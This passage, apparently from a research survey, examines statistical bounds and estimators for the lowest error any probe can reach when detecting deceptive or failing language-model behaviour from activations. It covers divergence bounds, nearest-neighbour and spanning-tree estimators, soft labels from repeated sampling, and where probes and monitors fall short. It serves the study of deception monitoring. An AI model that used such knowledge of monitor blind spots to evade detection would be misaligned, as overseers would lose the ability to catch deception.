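TV is hard to calculate for activations with thousands of dimensions because the integral requires both densities. *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* (2018) adds that the minimum inside the integral isn't smooth, which makes it hard to estimate. Statisticians therefore bound the Bayes error with other measures of distance. No probe can have an error rate below a lower bound on the Bayes error, and an upper bound guarantees that some detector does at least that well. The formulas below assume equal class frequencies.

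The Bhattacharyya coefficient ρ = ∫√(P₀(h)P₁(h))dh is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for disjoint ones. It bounds the Bayes error on both sides:

½ − ½√(1 − ρ²) ≤ Bayes error ≤ ρ/2.

The upper bound follows from min{a, b} ≤ √(ab). The lower bound follows from factoring |P₁ − P₀| into |√P₁ − √P₀|(√P₁ + √P₀) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives TV ≤ √(1 − ρ²). The coefficient ρ is popular because it has a closed formula for many common distributions. For two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, ρ = exp(−s²/8), so s = 1 gives ρ = 0.882 and a Bayes error between 0.265 and 0.441. Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014) prove in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure* that bounds from the Henze–Penrose divergence are at least as tight on both sides.

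The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P₁‖P₀), is the average of log(P₁(h)/P₀(h)) over activations from P₁. It gives only lower bounds on the Bayes error. Pinsker's inequality states that TV ≤ √(KL/2), and so

Bayes error ≥ ½ − ½√(KL/2),

with natural logarithms. The divergence between the normal clouds is s²/2, so s = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.25. At s = 2 the divergence is 2 and the bound is zero, and from there on Pinsker's inequality says nothing. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), never becomes empty while the divergence is finite. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) puts the point at which it becomes tighter than Pinsker's at about 1.6. It is still loose there. At s = 2 it gives 0.035, and a variant in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives 0.047, when the true Bayes error is 0.159.

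The Kullback–Leibler divergence can't give an upper bound on the Bayes error, because a few rare activations can make the divergence infinite. Suppose one deceptive response in a million produces an activation that honest responses never produce, and the others follow the honest distribution. KL(P₁‖P₀) is then infinite, but TV is one in a million and the Bayes error is almost ½. KL(P₀‖P₁), the other direction, is about one in a million. Because TV is symmetric, both inequalities hold with either direction, and the smaller divergence gives the tighter bound. The formulas can't be copied safely without checking the notation. For example, *On f-Divergences* (2018) states them for |P − Q|, which is twice TV.

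The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each class with the average M = (P₀ + P₁)/2:

JS = ½KL(P₁‖M) + ½KL(P₀‖M).

Measured in bits, it is the mutual information between the label and the activation. What remains, J = 1 − JS, is the conditional entropy of the label, meaning the uncertainty left after someone has seen the activation. *Hierarchical Multiclass Decompositions with Application to Authorship Determination* (2010) gives Lin's two bounds:

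J²/4 ≤ Bayes error ≤ J/2.

Fano's inequality gives a tighter lower bound from J. For two classes, it states that the binary entropy of the error, −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), is at least J, so the smallest e that satisfies this is a lower bound on the Bayes error. With s = 1, J is 0.839 bits and Fano's bound is 0.268, compared with 0.176 for Lin's. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) calls every point on Fano's curve sharp. The Bayes error lies on the curve when the Bayes classifier is equally likely to be wrong at every activation.

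The upper bound J/2 (Kovalevskij's bound) is exact in the opposite case, where a fraction q of activations carry no information about the label and the rest determine it. The Bayes error is then q/2 and J is q. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) derives tighter upper bounds, but this example shows that they can't hold for activations in general.

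The table gives the results for two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix and equal class frequencies. The divergences are exact, so every gap between a bound and the true value comes from the inequality itself.

| Quantity | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.383 | 0.683 |
| **Bayes error, exact** | **0.309** | **0.159** |
| Bhattacharyya, lower and upper bound | 0.265 to 0.441 | 0.102 to 0.303 |
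| Jensen–Shannon (Lin), lower and upper bound | 0.176 to 0.420 | 0.066 to 0.257 |
| Fano, lower bound | 0.268 | 0.115 |
| Pinsker, lower bound | 0.250 | 0 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber, lower bound | 0.186 | 0.035 |
| **Best AUROC, exact** | **0.760** | **0.921** |
| AUROC, upper bound from TV | 0.810 | 0.950 |

Even with the best of these bounds, someone who knew every divergence exactly at s = 2, but not TV, could conclude only that the highest possible accuracy lies between 74% and 88%.

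The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) also bounds how many independent readings a detector needs. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2026) proves that the Chernoff information, C, is at least as large as JS when both are in the same units. The error after n readings is at most ½exp(−nC), so log(1/(2ε))/JS readings are enough for an error of ε, with JS in nats. For s = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound gives 36 readings, while the exact formula for normal distributions gives 22.

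### Why samples can prove separation but not overlap

Researchers don't know the distributions, and have to work with samples. Proving that two classes are separable is straightforward. Any probe gives a lower bound on TV, because its flagged activations are one of the sets over which TV takes the maximum. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, add an allowance for sampling error. Let a₁ and a₀ be the shares of m₁ positive and m₀ negative test examples that the probe classifies correctly. With about 95% confidence in large samples,

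TV ≥ a₁ + a₀ − 1 − 1.645·√(a₁(1 − a₁)/m₁ + a₀(1 − a₀)/m₀).

If a probe classifies 69.1% of 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest responses correctly, the estimate of TV is 0.382. Subtracting the allowance of 0.034 gives TV ≥ 0.348, so the Bayes error is at most 0.326 when the classes are equally frequent. This bound needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions or the quality of the probe, but the test examples must be independent and must not have been used to train the probe or choose its threshold.

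A badly chosen threshold can hide a real difference in a probe's scores. Michel and Näf drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution in 12 dimensions and 10,000 from a distribution that was the same except that 1% of points came from a cloud centred elsewhere. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell the two samples apart. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it correctly classified 5,121 points from the first sample and 4,850 from the second, slightly worse than guessing. With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 75 points from the second sample and only 13 from the first, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand trials. If only a small fraction of the responses in a deceptive data set contain any deception, accuracy at the default threshold could miss the signal in the same way. Michel and Näf also give a version of their bound that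 remains valid when the cutoff is chosen from the data.

A reported AUROC can serve the same purpose. Solving the AUROC bound for TV gives TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)), so the AUROC of 0.979 for the linear probe in AgentDecept implies a TV of at least 0.795, apart from sampling error. A probe's cross-entropy on fresh data can also be used, because it is never below the conditional entropy J. By Kovalevskij's bound, a test loss of 0.6 bits therefore implies a Bayes error of at most 0.3, again apart from sampling error. The same loss can't be used in Fano's inequality, which needs a value no larger than J. A weak probe's loss is above J, so the result could overstate the minimum error of all probes.

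The choice of divergence affects how much one can certify from a sample. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) study how much one text in a pair reveals about the other. Without assumptions about the distribution, a method that uses only how often pairs recur among N samples can reliably certify no more than about log(2kN²) of ordinary mutual information, where a larger k makes the guarantee stronger. With N = 1,000 and k = 20, this limit is 17.5 nats, and each further nat requires about 65% more samples. For the version of mutual information based on total variation (TV), the limit is 1 − 1/(2kN²), almost the maximum of 1.

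Proving overlap requires an upper bound on TV, and without assumptions no finite sample can provide a useful one. In one possible world, deceptive and honest responses both produce activations from the same smooth distribution, so TV is 0. In another, each class has its own set of 100 million points, drawn at random from that distribution, and produces only those points, all equally often. The two sets share no points, so TV is 1.

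A researcher who collects 1,000 examples of each class has only about a 1% chance of seeing any point twice in the second world. Without a repeat, the sample looks exactly like one from the first world. A method that gives a valid upper bound on TV with 95% confidence must return 1 in the second world at least 95% of the time, so it must also return 1 at least 94% of the time in the first world, where the true value is 0. Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because a second world with more points would make repeats just as rare.

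Real activations resemble the second world whenever the text determines the label, because injectivity then makes TV equal to 1, however similar the two clouds look. Sadasivan and colleagues attribute a version of this objection, about detecting AI-written text, to Kirchenbauer and others. Language models choose words with a pseudorandom number generator, so they can produce only a limited set of texts, and a person would almost never write one of them. TV is then almost 1, so the AUROC bound places almost no limit on a detector.

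Sadasivan and colleagues address this by considering only efficient detectors. They define a computational TV as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set an efficient algorithm can recognise. The AUROC bound holds for efficient detectors with this value in place of TV, and using a good pseudorandom generator changes the value only negligibly. The same substitution works for any family of probes. For linear probes, the relevant distance is the largest gap between detection rate and false-positive rate that any linear score and threshold can achieve. In the XOR layout, TV is 1 but this linear distance is only 0.5, which matches the best line's accuracy of 75%. Finite samples can give an upper bound on the linear distance if the examples greatly outnumber the dimensions. Enough data can therefore show that no linear probe will work well, but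 this doesn't rule out other kinds of probe.

Researchers have to assume something about the distributions to get an upper bound on TV itself. Michel and Näf note that earlier estimators require the distributions to be discrete or to belong to a known class. Such an assumption can determine the result, so fitting two normal distributions with a shared covariance matrix to the earlier combination of clouds and XOR coordinates gives a Bayes error of about 0.309, however many examples there are, when the true value is 0.

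Merging different activations or texts before estimating TV makes the calculation easier, but merging can lower TV and never raise it, so even the exact value for the merged data is only a lower bound on TV for the original data. Sadasivan and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group's label, and estimated TV between text from the web and text from four sizes of GPT-2. The estimates fell as the models grew, which they took as support for the view that better models are harder to detect, but a falling lower bound doesn't show that TV for the full text is falling. Their experiment on an artificial language is stronger evidence because they knew all the probabilities and could calculate TV exactly. TV also fell there as the models grew, though the sequences were only three tokens long.

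## How is the Bayes error estimated from labelled activations?

Labelled activations alone can't prove that the two distributions overlap, so every estimate of the Bayes error depends on an assumption. Methods based on nearest neighbours or spanning trees assume that the sample is dense enough for neighbouring activations to have almost the same posterior probability. Other methods assume a shape for the two distributions.

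### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour rule (1NN) gives each activation the label of the closest other activation in the sample. Its error is the share of labels it gets wrong. With enough examples, the neighbour lies at practically the same point h and has the same posterior p(h), so the two labels are like two independent draws. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the error of the rule therefore approaches

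R = E[2p(1 − p)].

Let r be the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the unavoidable error at h. Then 2p(1 − p) = 2r(1 − r). This is never less than r, because r is at most one half, so R is at least the Bayes error e. And since 2r(1 − r) is a concave function of r, its average is at most 2e(1 − e). Cover and Hart published this result, e ≤ R ≤ 2e(1 − e), in 1967. Solving the right-hand side for e gives a range for the Bayes error:

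(1 − √(1 − 2R))/2 ≤ e ≤ R.

A nearest-neighbour error of 0.36 thus implies a Bayes error between 0.235 and 0.36. For the normal clouds with separation s = 1, R is 0.398, which implies a Bayes error between 0.274 and 0.398. The true value is 0.309.

A majority vote among k neighbours narrows the range. For two classes and k above 2, the lower end is the vote's error divided by 1 + √(1/k), which is 83% of the error when k = 25. This bound is by Devroye, and *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) uses it in a comparison of estimators. If k grows with the sample size, but more slowly, the vote's error converges to the Bayes error.

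These bounds hold only in the limit of infinite data. In smaller samples the upper bound still holds, apart from sampling error, because the nearest-neighbour rule is a classifier and no classifier has an error below the Bayes error. The lower bound, however, can be far too high. Suppose two normal clouds have s = 2, and so a Bayes error of 0.159, with the same spread in each of 4,096 dimensions, and a researcher collects 1,000 activations from each class. The squared distance from one activation to another averages 8,192 within a class and 8,196 between classes, with a standard deviation of about 157 across neighbours in both cases. The class of the nearest neighbour is therefore almost random. The rule would be wrong about 48% of the time, and the formula would give a lower bound of about 0.40. A difference-of-means probe trained on the same examples would have an error of about 0.28, well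 below that bound.

### Counting edges in a spanning tree

The method of Berisha and colleagues estimates the Henze–Penrose divergence, which for equal class frequencies is

D = 1 − 2∫P₀(h)P₁(h)/(P₀(h) + P₁(h)) dh.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for disjoint ones. To estimate it, one pools the N activations from both classes and builds the minimum spanning tree, the network of straight edges that connects all of them with the smallest total length. One then counts the edges that join a deceptive response to an honest one. If there are C of these, the estimate of D is 1 − 2C/N, and the bounds are

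½ − ½√D ≤ Bayes error ≤ ½ − ½D.

The tree has more mixed edges when the classes overlap than when they form separate clusters. With 1,000 activations from each class and 720 mixed edges, D is 0.28 and the Bayes error lies between 0.235 and 0.36.

That is the same range as for a nearest-neighbour error of 0.36. Rearranging the integral shows that ½ − ½D equals E[2p(1 − p)], so the two methods converge to the same quantity and the same bounds. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that either is right. Renggli and colleagues also note the similarity, and expect the nearest-neighbour graph to give slightly lower errors than the tree.

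Berisha and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to D as the sample grows, if the distributions have densities. It converged slowly in their test on two normal clouds in eight dimensions, where the Bayes error is 10%. Their estimated upper bound averaged 18.2% with 100 points, 16.9% with 500 and 16.5% with 1,000. The exact upper bound for these clouds is 14.6%, so the estimate with 1,000 points was still almost two percentage points too high. It was still tighter than the Bhattacharyya bound, which was 22.0% even when calculated from the true means and variances.

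*A Dimension-Independent discriminant between distributions* (2018) replaces the tree with a matching, which pairs the activations to minimize the total distance within pairs. It describes the resulting estimator as dimension-independent, unlike the one based on the tree. But the pairing still depends on the distances between activations, and in the example with 4,096 dimensions those distances contained almost no information about the classes.

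### Assuming a shape for the distributions

If both classes are normal clouds with the same covariance matrix, the Bayes error is Φ(−s/2). The plug-in method estimates the two means and the covariance matrix from the sample, calculates ŝ from them and reads off the error. It doesn't need close neighbours, but ŝ is biased upward when there are many dimensions. With n examples of each class in d dimensions, the average value of ŝ² is

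(2n − 2)/(2n − d − 3) · (s² + 2d/n).

Chance moves the two estimated means slightly apart in every coordinate, which adds the term 2d/n. The estimated covariance matrix also understates the spread in some directions, so inverting it exaggerates any difference between the means along those directions. This produces the factor in front.

If the two classes have identical distributions, the true Bayes error is 0.5, but the method underestimates it. With 1,000 examples of each class in 1,000 dimensions, the average of ŝ² is 4.0, so the estimated error is about 0.16. With 5,000 examples of each class in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.20. With 1,000 of each in 4,096 dimensions, the method gives no estimate because the sample covariance matrix has no inverse.

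For normal data, solving the formula for s² removes this bias. In the case with 1,000 dimensions and identical classes, the corrected estimate of s² would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.13, small enough that a true value of 1 would be noticeable. But the correction doesn't help when the assumed shape of the data is wrong, so the method still misses signals such as the XOR coordinates.

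Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, fit a more flexible model called a normalizing flow, in which each data point is x = T(z). Here z comes from a normal distribution with a different mean for each class, and T is an invertible neural network. Training adjusts T and the normal distributions together to make the observed data as probable as possible. The fitted model has the same Bayes error as its normal distributions, because an invertible transformation multiplies the densities of both classes at a point by the same factor. The factor cancels in their ratio, so the posterior probabilities don't change.

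The result is the exact Bayes error of an approximate distribution, so it is only as good as the approximation. For the image collection CIFAR-10, Theisen and colleagues estimated a Bayes error of 2.46%, although a published classifier had already reached an error of 0.3%. The best published error was below the estimated minimum on six of their eleven image data sets, though some of the differences were small enough that chance could explain them. They suspect that CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, with 3,072 numbers each, were too few to train the flow well. Activations in many language models contain about as many numbers, and data sets of deceptive behaviour usually have far fewer examples. They also say there is no obvious way to check how close such an estimate is to the true Bayes error.

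With two classes, the model is also restricted because T doesn't change the posterior probabilities, so they always have the distribution that two normal clouds with some separation s would produce. For example, suppose 60% of activations carry no information about the label and the other 40% determine it completely. The Bayes error is then 0.3, but no T can turn two normal clouds with a shared covariance into such data. Behaviour data could easily look like this if many of the responses labelled deceptive contain no trace of deception.

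### Ensembles of probes

Another approach trains several probes and averages their predicted probabilities, without modelling the activations. The error of this ensemble on fresh data is an upper bound on the Bayes error, like that of any classifier, and is often lower than the errors of its members. Averaging min(p̂, 1 − p̂) over the data, where p̂ is the ensemble's probability that a response is deceptive, would give the Bayes error if p̂ were the true posterior. If p̂ is only calibrated, so that exactly 70% of responses with p̂ = 0.7 are deceptive, the average equals the ensemble's own error rate and gives no tighter bound. The average can be lower than that error rate only if the probabilities are miscalibrated.

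A bolder calculation uses how much averaging the probes reduces their error. Suppose each of M probes has an error of B + A, where B is the Bayes error, and averaging reduces the excess from A to A/M, as it would if the probes' excess mistakes were independent. B can then be calculated from the individual and ensemble errors. If ten probes each have an error of 0.36 and their ensemble has an error of 0.32, B is about 0.316. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the probes share, so the calculation counts them as Bayes error. Ten linear probes on the clouds with XOR coordinates would all miss the same signal, so the estimate of B would be near 0.309 instead of 0.

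### Projections change the question

Researchers usually reduce data with thousands of dimensions before estimating its Bayes error. Renggli and colleagues found that every estimator they tested needed some transformation of real data to work adequately. They note that such a transformation may raise the Bayes error, though no processing of the activations can ever lower it. Even a perfect estimate made after projection therefore does not measure signals that the projection removed.

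Principal component analysis, the usual way of reducing dimensions, is risky here because it keeps the directions in which the data vary most, which may not be the ones that separate the classes. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the same distribution in both classes, while a second has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and means that differ by 2 between classes. The first principal component is then the first coordinate, and keeping only that one raises the Bayes error from 0.159 to 0.5.

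Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. If no direction has zero variance to begin with, whitening is invertible and does not change the Bayes error. It does change which activations are neighbours, and therefore the nearest-neighbour and spanning-tree estimates. Researchers can use this to check an estimate by whitening the activations and estimating again. If the result changes substantially, at least one of the two values is wrong. The same reasoning applies to comparisons between layers. If the text determines the activation at both layers and can be recovered from either, as the injectivity theorem implies for idealised models, the exact Bayes error is the same at both. A difference between their estimates then reflects how the activations are arranged, which may greatly affect a probe's performance but is not evidence of lost information.

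### Tests with a known answer

The most direct way to judge an estimator is to run it on artificial data whose Bayes error is known. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) did this for nearest-neighbour, Henze–Penrose and kernel density estimators in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*. (A kernel density estimator approximates each class's density by placing a small bump on every example and adding up the bumps.) Their data had 2 to 30 features, all of which helped to separate the classes, and Bayes errors from 1% to 49%. The simplest arrangement was two normal clouds, and the hardest was a bull's-eye, with one class in a central cloud and an outer shell and the other in a shell between them. They ran over 2,500 simulations in each setting and wanted 95% of an estimator's errors to fall within a range of 5 percentage points.

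The table shows the width of that range in percentage points, for 2,500 examples of each class and the best estimator that assumes no particular shape.

| Features | Two clouds | Bull's-eye |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| 12 | not tested | 14.7 |
| 30 | 14.7 | not tested |

These figures overstate how accurate the method would be in practice, because Wheat and colleagues could pick the best estimator for each cell by comparing it with the true Bayes error, which is unknown for real activations. The most accurate estimator also changed with the number of features. With few features it was usually the upper nearest-neighbour bound, with more it was the midpoint between the bounds, and with many it was often the lower bound. One would expect this pattern if distant neighbours push both bounds upward until the lower one is close to the true error and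 no longer works as a lower bound.

Standard kernel density estimators erred in the other direction. On interleaved clouds with ten features and 2,500 examples per class, the best of them had a typical error of about 28 percentage points and tended to put the Bayes error far too low. Wheat and colleagues designed a new version that leaves each example out of the density estimate used to score it. Its typical error in the same setting was about 5 points, but it was not the best estimator for any of their arrangements. The choice of estimator could therefore change how someone interprets a weak probe. They may wrongly blame overlap if they use a neighbour-based estimate, or believe there is a strong signal that isn't there if they use a standard kernel estimate. Wheat and colleagues suggest that combining estimators with opposite biases might help, but the only combination they tested, an average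 of two, never met their target.

A correct assumption about the shape of the data helped far more. For the two clouds with 30 features, a naive Bayes classifier had a range of 3.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the best estimator without the assumption. The classifier assumes here that, within each class, every feature is normally distributed and independent of the others. On the interleaved clouds, where that assumption is false, it was never the best estimator. Some error in the estimate would remain even if the distributions were fully known. When Wheat and colleagues ran the true Bayes classifier on samples of 1,000 per class from interleaved clouds, its measured error still had a 95% range of 3.6 points, because some samples are easier to classify than others.

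*ProbabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark with exact class probabilities, includes nearest-neighbour estimators with samples of 200 to 2,000 cases. According to the paper, the estimators' bounds describe average errors in the limit of large samples and are not confidence intervals for a finite sample.

Real data have no known Bayes error, but Renggli and colleagues found a way to control how it changes. In their FeeBee benchmark, they replace each label with probability ρ by one drawn at random. For two classes this raises the Bayes error from e to exactly

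e + ρ(½ − e).

For example, if e is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, the new value is 0.35. Since e lies between 0 and the best published error, the formula gives a lower and an upper limit at every noise level. FeeBee measures how far an estimator's results fall outside these limits, on a scale where 0 means they never do and 1 is the score of random guessing.

They tested nearest-neighbour methods, the spanning tree and density estimators on three image collections and three collections of reviews. The best lower bounds scored 0.02 to 0.06 on the images. On the two-class reviews, the closest of these data to a behaviour detector's task, the best lower bounds scored 0.15 for IMDB and 0.29 for SST2, and the best upper bounds scored 0.28 and 0.42. No estimator was best at both kinds of bound. On Yelp, the third review collection, one nearest-neighbour method got a perfect lower-bound score even though it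 visibly failed to follow the noise. The best published error on Yelp was 27.8%, which made the limits too loose to reveal this failure.

The lower bounds from nearest neighbours and the spanning tree failed mainly by being too high. For two classes, adding label noise moves the 1NN lower bound linearly toward one half, so its FeeBee score can be converted back into an estimate for the original labels. On IMDB, the score of 0.25 corresponds to an estimated minimum error of about 16%, although a published classifier had reached 3.8%. The estimator may not account for the whole gap, because the published classifier used the reviews themselves, while the estimators used fixed-length vectors that pretrained models computed from them, which may have lost some of the signal.

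Renggli and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which is a linear probe, on the same kinds of vectors. Its error gave a much better upper bound than nearest neighbours, with an excess of 0.10 instead of 0.38 on Yelp. A specialised estimator may therefore not improve on the upper bound from an ordinary probe. It also gives a lower bound, which a probe can't, but that bound is unreliable.

### What no estimator can promise

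A better estimator might improve on these results, but Antos, Devroye and Györfi proved in 1999 that none can guarantee how fast its error will fall on every distribution. As Berisha and colleagues summarise the theorem, for any fixed estimator there is a distribution on which its error shrinks arbitrarily slowly. For any proposed rate, however slow, the error on some distribution will repeatedly exceed it as the sample grows. An estimator can still converge to the true Bayes error for every distribution, as nearest neighbours do when k grows at a suitable pace, but no single sample size is large enough to ensure an accurate estimate for all of them.

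A guarantee therefore has to restrict the distributions. *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* derives a rate for the spanning-tree estimator, but by the theorem, that rate can't hold for every pair of classes. Estimators that assume only smoothness tend to need impossible amounts of data in high dimensions. Theisen and colleagues note that most divergence estimators compare points within small balls of radius ε and need on the order of (1/ε)^d samples in d dimensions. For ε = ½ and 4,096 dimensions, that number has more than 1,200 digits.

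A related limit applies to methods that first estimate a divergence and then convert it into a bound on the Bayes error. Robertson and Koyejo show why in their proof that samples can certify only a modest amount of ordinary mutual information. They simplify a distribution over pairs of texts by keeping the kN² most common pairs, giving the next kN² equal probability and discarding the rest. With probability at least 1 − 1/k, a sample of N pairs from the simplified distribution has the same pattern of repeats as one from the original. A method that looks only at this pattern therefore can't safely report more information than the simplified distribution contains. Switching to total variation mostly avoids this limit, but it only helps to certify that two classes differ, not that they overlap.

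Apparently no published study has applied these estimators to a language model's activations to judge a behaviour detector, though one may exist. The closest thing to a test is the review data in FeeBee, which concern the sentiment of a text. Raw activations have a few thousand dimensions, and often only a few thousand examples are available. Under those conditions, neighbour-based estimates can be too high by more than 20 points, and the uncorrected plug-in method can be too low by 30. The estimate could be informative if the activations vary along only a handful of directions, or if normal distributions describe them well, but the researcher would have to show this separately. A method that uses soft labels, meaning the probability of each label for each example, avoids this difficulty because it never uses the activations, as *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with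 soft labels and calibration* points out.

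## Can the ceiling be measured by sampling the model repeatedly?

No finite sample of activations can prove that two classes overlap, because the sample almost never contains the same activation twice. When the label is something the model has not done yet, a researcher can get around this by running the same prompt repeatedly. Each run produces the same activation at the end of the prompt, but the model samples a new answer. If it refuses in some runs and complies in others, that activation has occurred with both labels, and any probe that reads it will be wrong in some of the runs. The share of runs in which the behaviour occurs estimates p, the probability of the behaviour given that activation. This p is the soft label, as opposed to a hard label of yes or no.

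### Averaging the uncertainty

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error from soft labels alone. For n examples with soft labels p₁ to pₙ,

estimated Bayes error = (1/n) Σ min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ).

The Bayes error is the expected value, over prompts, of the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of the behaviour on a given prompt. Averaging the smaller value over a sample of prompts estimates this error. If four equally common prompts have probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the smaller values are 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, and their mean is 0.175.

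To calculate the best AUROC, suppose each prompt runs ten times and the behaviour occurs exactly as often as expected. Then 15 runs show the behaviour and 25 don't, which makes 375 pairs of one run with it and one without. Scoring every run by its prompt's p ranks 321 pairs correctly and ties on the 43 pairs from the same prompt. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.913, and no probe that reads the end of the prompt can be expected to do better.

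This calculation does not use the activations. A nearest-neighbour estimate has to find other examples with a similar p, which is very hard in thousands of dimensions, whereas repeated runs measure p for each prompt separately. Ishida and colleagues prove that with exact soft labels the estimate is right on average and, with probability 1 − δ, lies within √(log(2/δ)/(8n)) of the Bayes error. For n = 1,000 independently drawn prompts and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.021, whatever the dimension.

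These soft labels describe prompts, but the result also applies to activations because different prompts almost surely produce different activations. If some prompts did share an activation, the Bayes error for probes could be higher but not lower. The choice of prompts matters more, because a test set of obviously harmless and obviously dangerous requests will have soft labels near 0 and 1, and so a low Bayes error, even if the model is unpredictable on borderline requests.

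### Too few runs make the ceiling look too high

In practice, researchers have to estimate p as the frequency of the behaviour in m runs. With m = 10, a prompt with p = 0.5 will often split six to four or seven to three, and the formula always uses the smaller share, so the prompt contributes 0.377 on average instead of 0.5. A prompt with p = 0.1 contributes almost exactly 0.1, because the formula uses the wrong share only when the behaviour occurs in six or more of the ten runs, which is very rare. The average estimate for the four prompts is 0.144, compared with a true value of 0.175. The shortfall at p = 0.5 is about 0.4/√m, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1,600 runs of the prompt.

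*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, by Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, proves that this bias is never upward. For a given prompt, its size is at most the smaller of p(1 − p)/(|2p − 1|m) and √(1.57/m). It therefore shrinks quickly as m grows if the model is consistent, but slowly if p is close to one half.

Because the estimate of Bayes error is biased only downward, a finite sample can show that overlap exists. If 1,000 independent prompts with ten runs each give an estimate of 0.144, subtracting 0.019 for sampling error leaves a Bayes error of at least 0.125 with 95% confidence. A probe's score could never establish this lower bound. The bound holds only if the labels are correct.

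Ishida and colleagues propose a correction that leads to an upper limit. They show that the bias vanishes if one knows whether each p is above or below one half, because one then doesn't need to pick the smaller share. A researcher can guess the side from half of the runs and measure the frequency on the other half. Wrong guesses can only raise the average result, which is 0.178 for the four prompts with ten runs each. Together, the two versions put the Bayes error between about 0.144 and 0.178, apart from sampling error.

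General formulas that bound the bias are less helpful. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama apply two of them to 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, divided into animals and everything else, with about 50 human labels per image. The earlier formula, by Ishida and colleagues, limits the bias to 0.557, which is more than any two-class Bayes error can be. The new one limits it to 0.00276, but it requires an upper limit on the Bayes error as an input. They use 0.0005, the error rate of a published image classifier. Since the estimate can't be negative, it can't fall short of the Bayes error by more than 0.0005 anyway, so the new formula adds nothing in this case. With ten runs per prompt and a Bayes error known only to be at most 0.2, the new formula gives a limit of about 0.30, so splitting the runs is more useful.

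Small samples can distort the best AUROC far more. Suppose every prompt produces the behaviour in 1% of its runs. No score computed at the end of the prompt can then have an AUROC above 0.5, but a researcher who runs each prompt ten times and ranks the prompts by measured frequency will find an AUROC of about 0.96. This happens because every run with the behaviour comes from a prompt with at least one occurrence, while most other runs come from prompts with none. Scoring each run by the frequency in the other nine runs of the same prompt solves this, because a run's own outcome no longer affects its score.

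The two calculations can also differ a lot on real data. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, tried both on tau2-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with about four attempts per task. Across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent configuration, the median AUROC was 0.954 when an attempt's own outcome counted towards its score and 0.855 when it did not. The best score available before an attempt starts should lie between these figures, because the first is biased upward and the second is biased downward by the noise in a ranking based on three other attempts.

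### Differences between prompts and between runs

A probe at the end of the prompt gives every run of that prompt the same score, so its AUROC within a single prompt is exactly 0.5, however high its overall AUROC is. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, failing once on the first and nine times on the second. Scoring each attempt by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 attempts but can't distinguish failures from successes within either task.

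They split the AUROC over all attempts into two parts:

overall AUROC = w · (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) · (AUROC across tasks),

where w is the share of failure–success pairs that come from the same model and task. In their data w is below 0.07%, so the overall AUROC contains almost no information about a monitor's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. On 80,036 attempts at coding tasks, scoring each attempt by the failure rate of the others gave an overall AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that read the first five turns of each attempt scored 0.686 overall and 0.543 within tasks.

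*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) uses the same kind of split for reasoning problems. It warns that scoring each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem works well across problems but gives an AUROC of 0 within one problem. A correct attempt always has one fewer success among the other attempts than an incorrect one does, so the score ranks every correct attempt below every incorrect one. The right baseline within a problem is 0.5.

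Early in a run, linear probes on the activations of two open models were also poor at distinguishing attempts at the same task. A researcher can't tell from repeated attempts from the beginning whether those probes were too weak or the outcome was still open. To find out, they would have to stop each run at the point where the probe reads the activations and sample many continuations from there. Suppose the prompt with p = 0.5 leads equally often to two openings, after which the behaviour has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. A probe that reads the activations after the opening then has an unavoidable error of 0.1 on this prompt instead of 0.5. If nothing changes for the other three prompts, the Bayes error falls from 0.175 to 0.075.

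*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* labels partial solutions in this way. Two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters) attempted hard mathematics problems. The researchers divided each wrong solution into steps and sampled 4 to 16 continuations (rollouts) from the start and from about every second step. They call a wrong solution a near miss if more than 10% of rollouts still succeed at the last step tested. In another type of failure, which could be called a fatal step, the success rate starts above 10% but stays at or below 10% from some step onward. The remaining problems were too hard for the model from the start.

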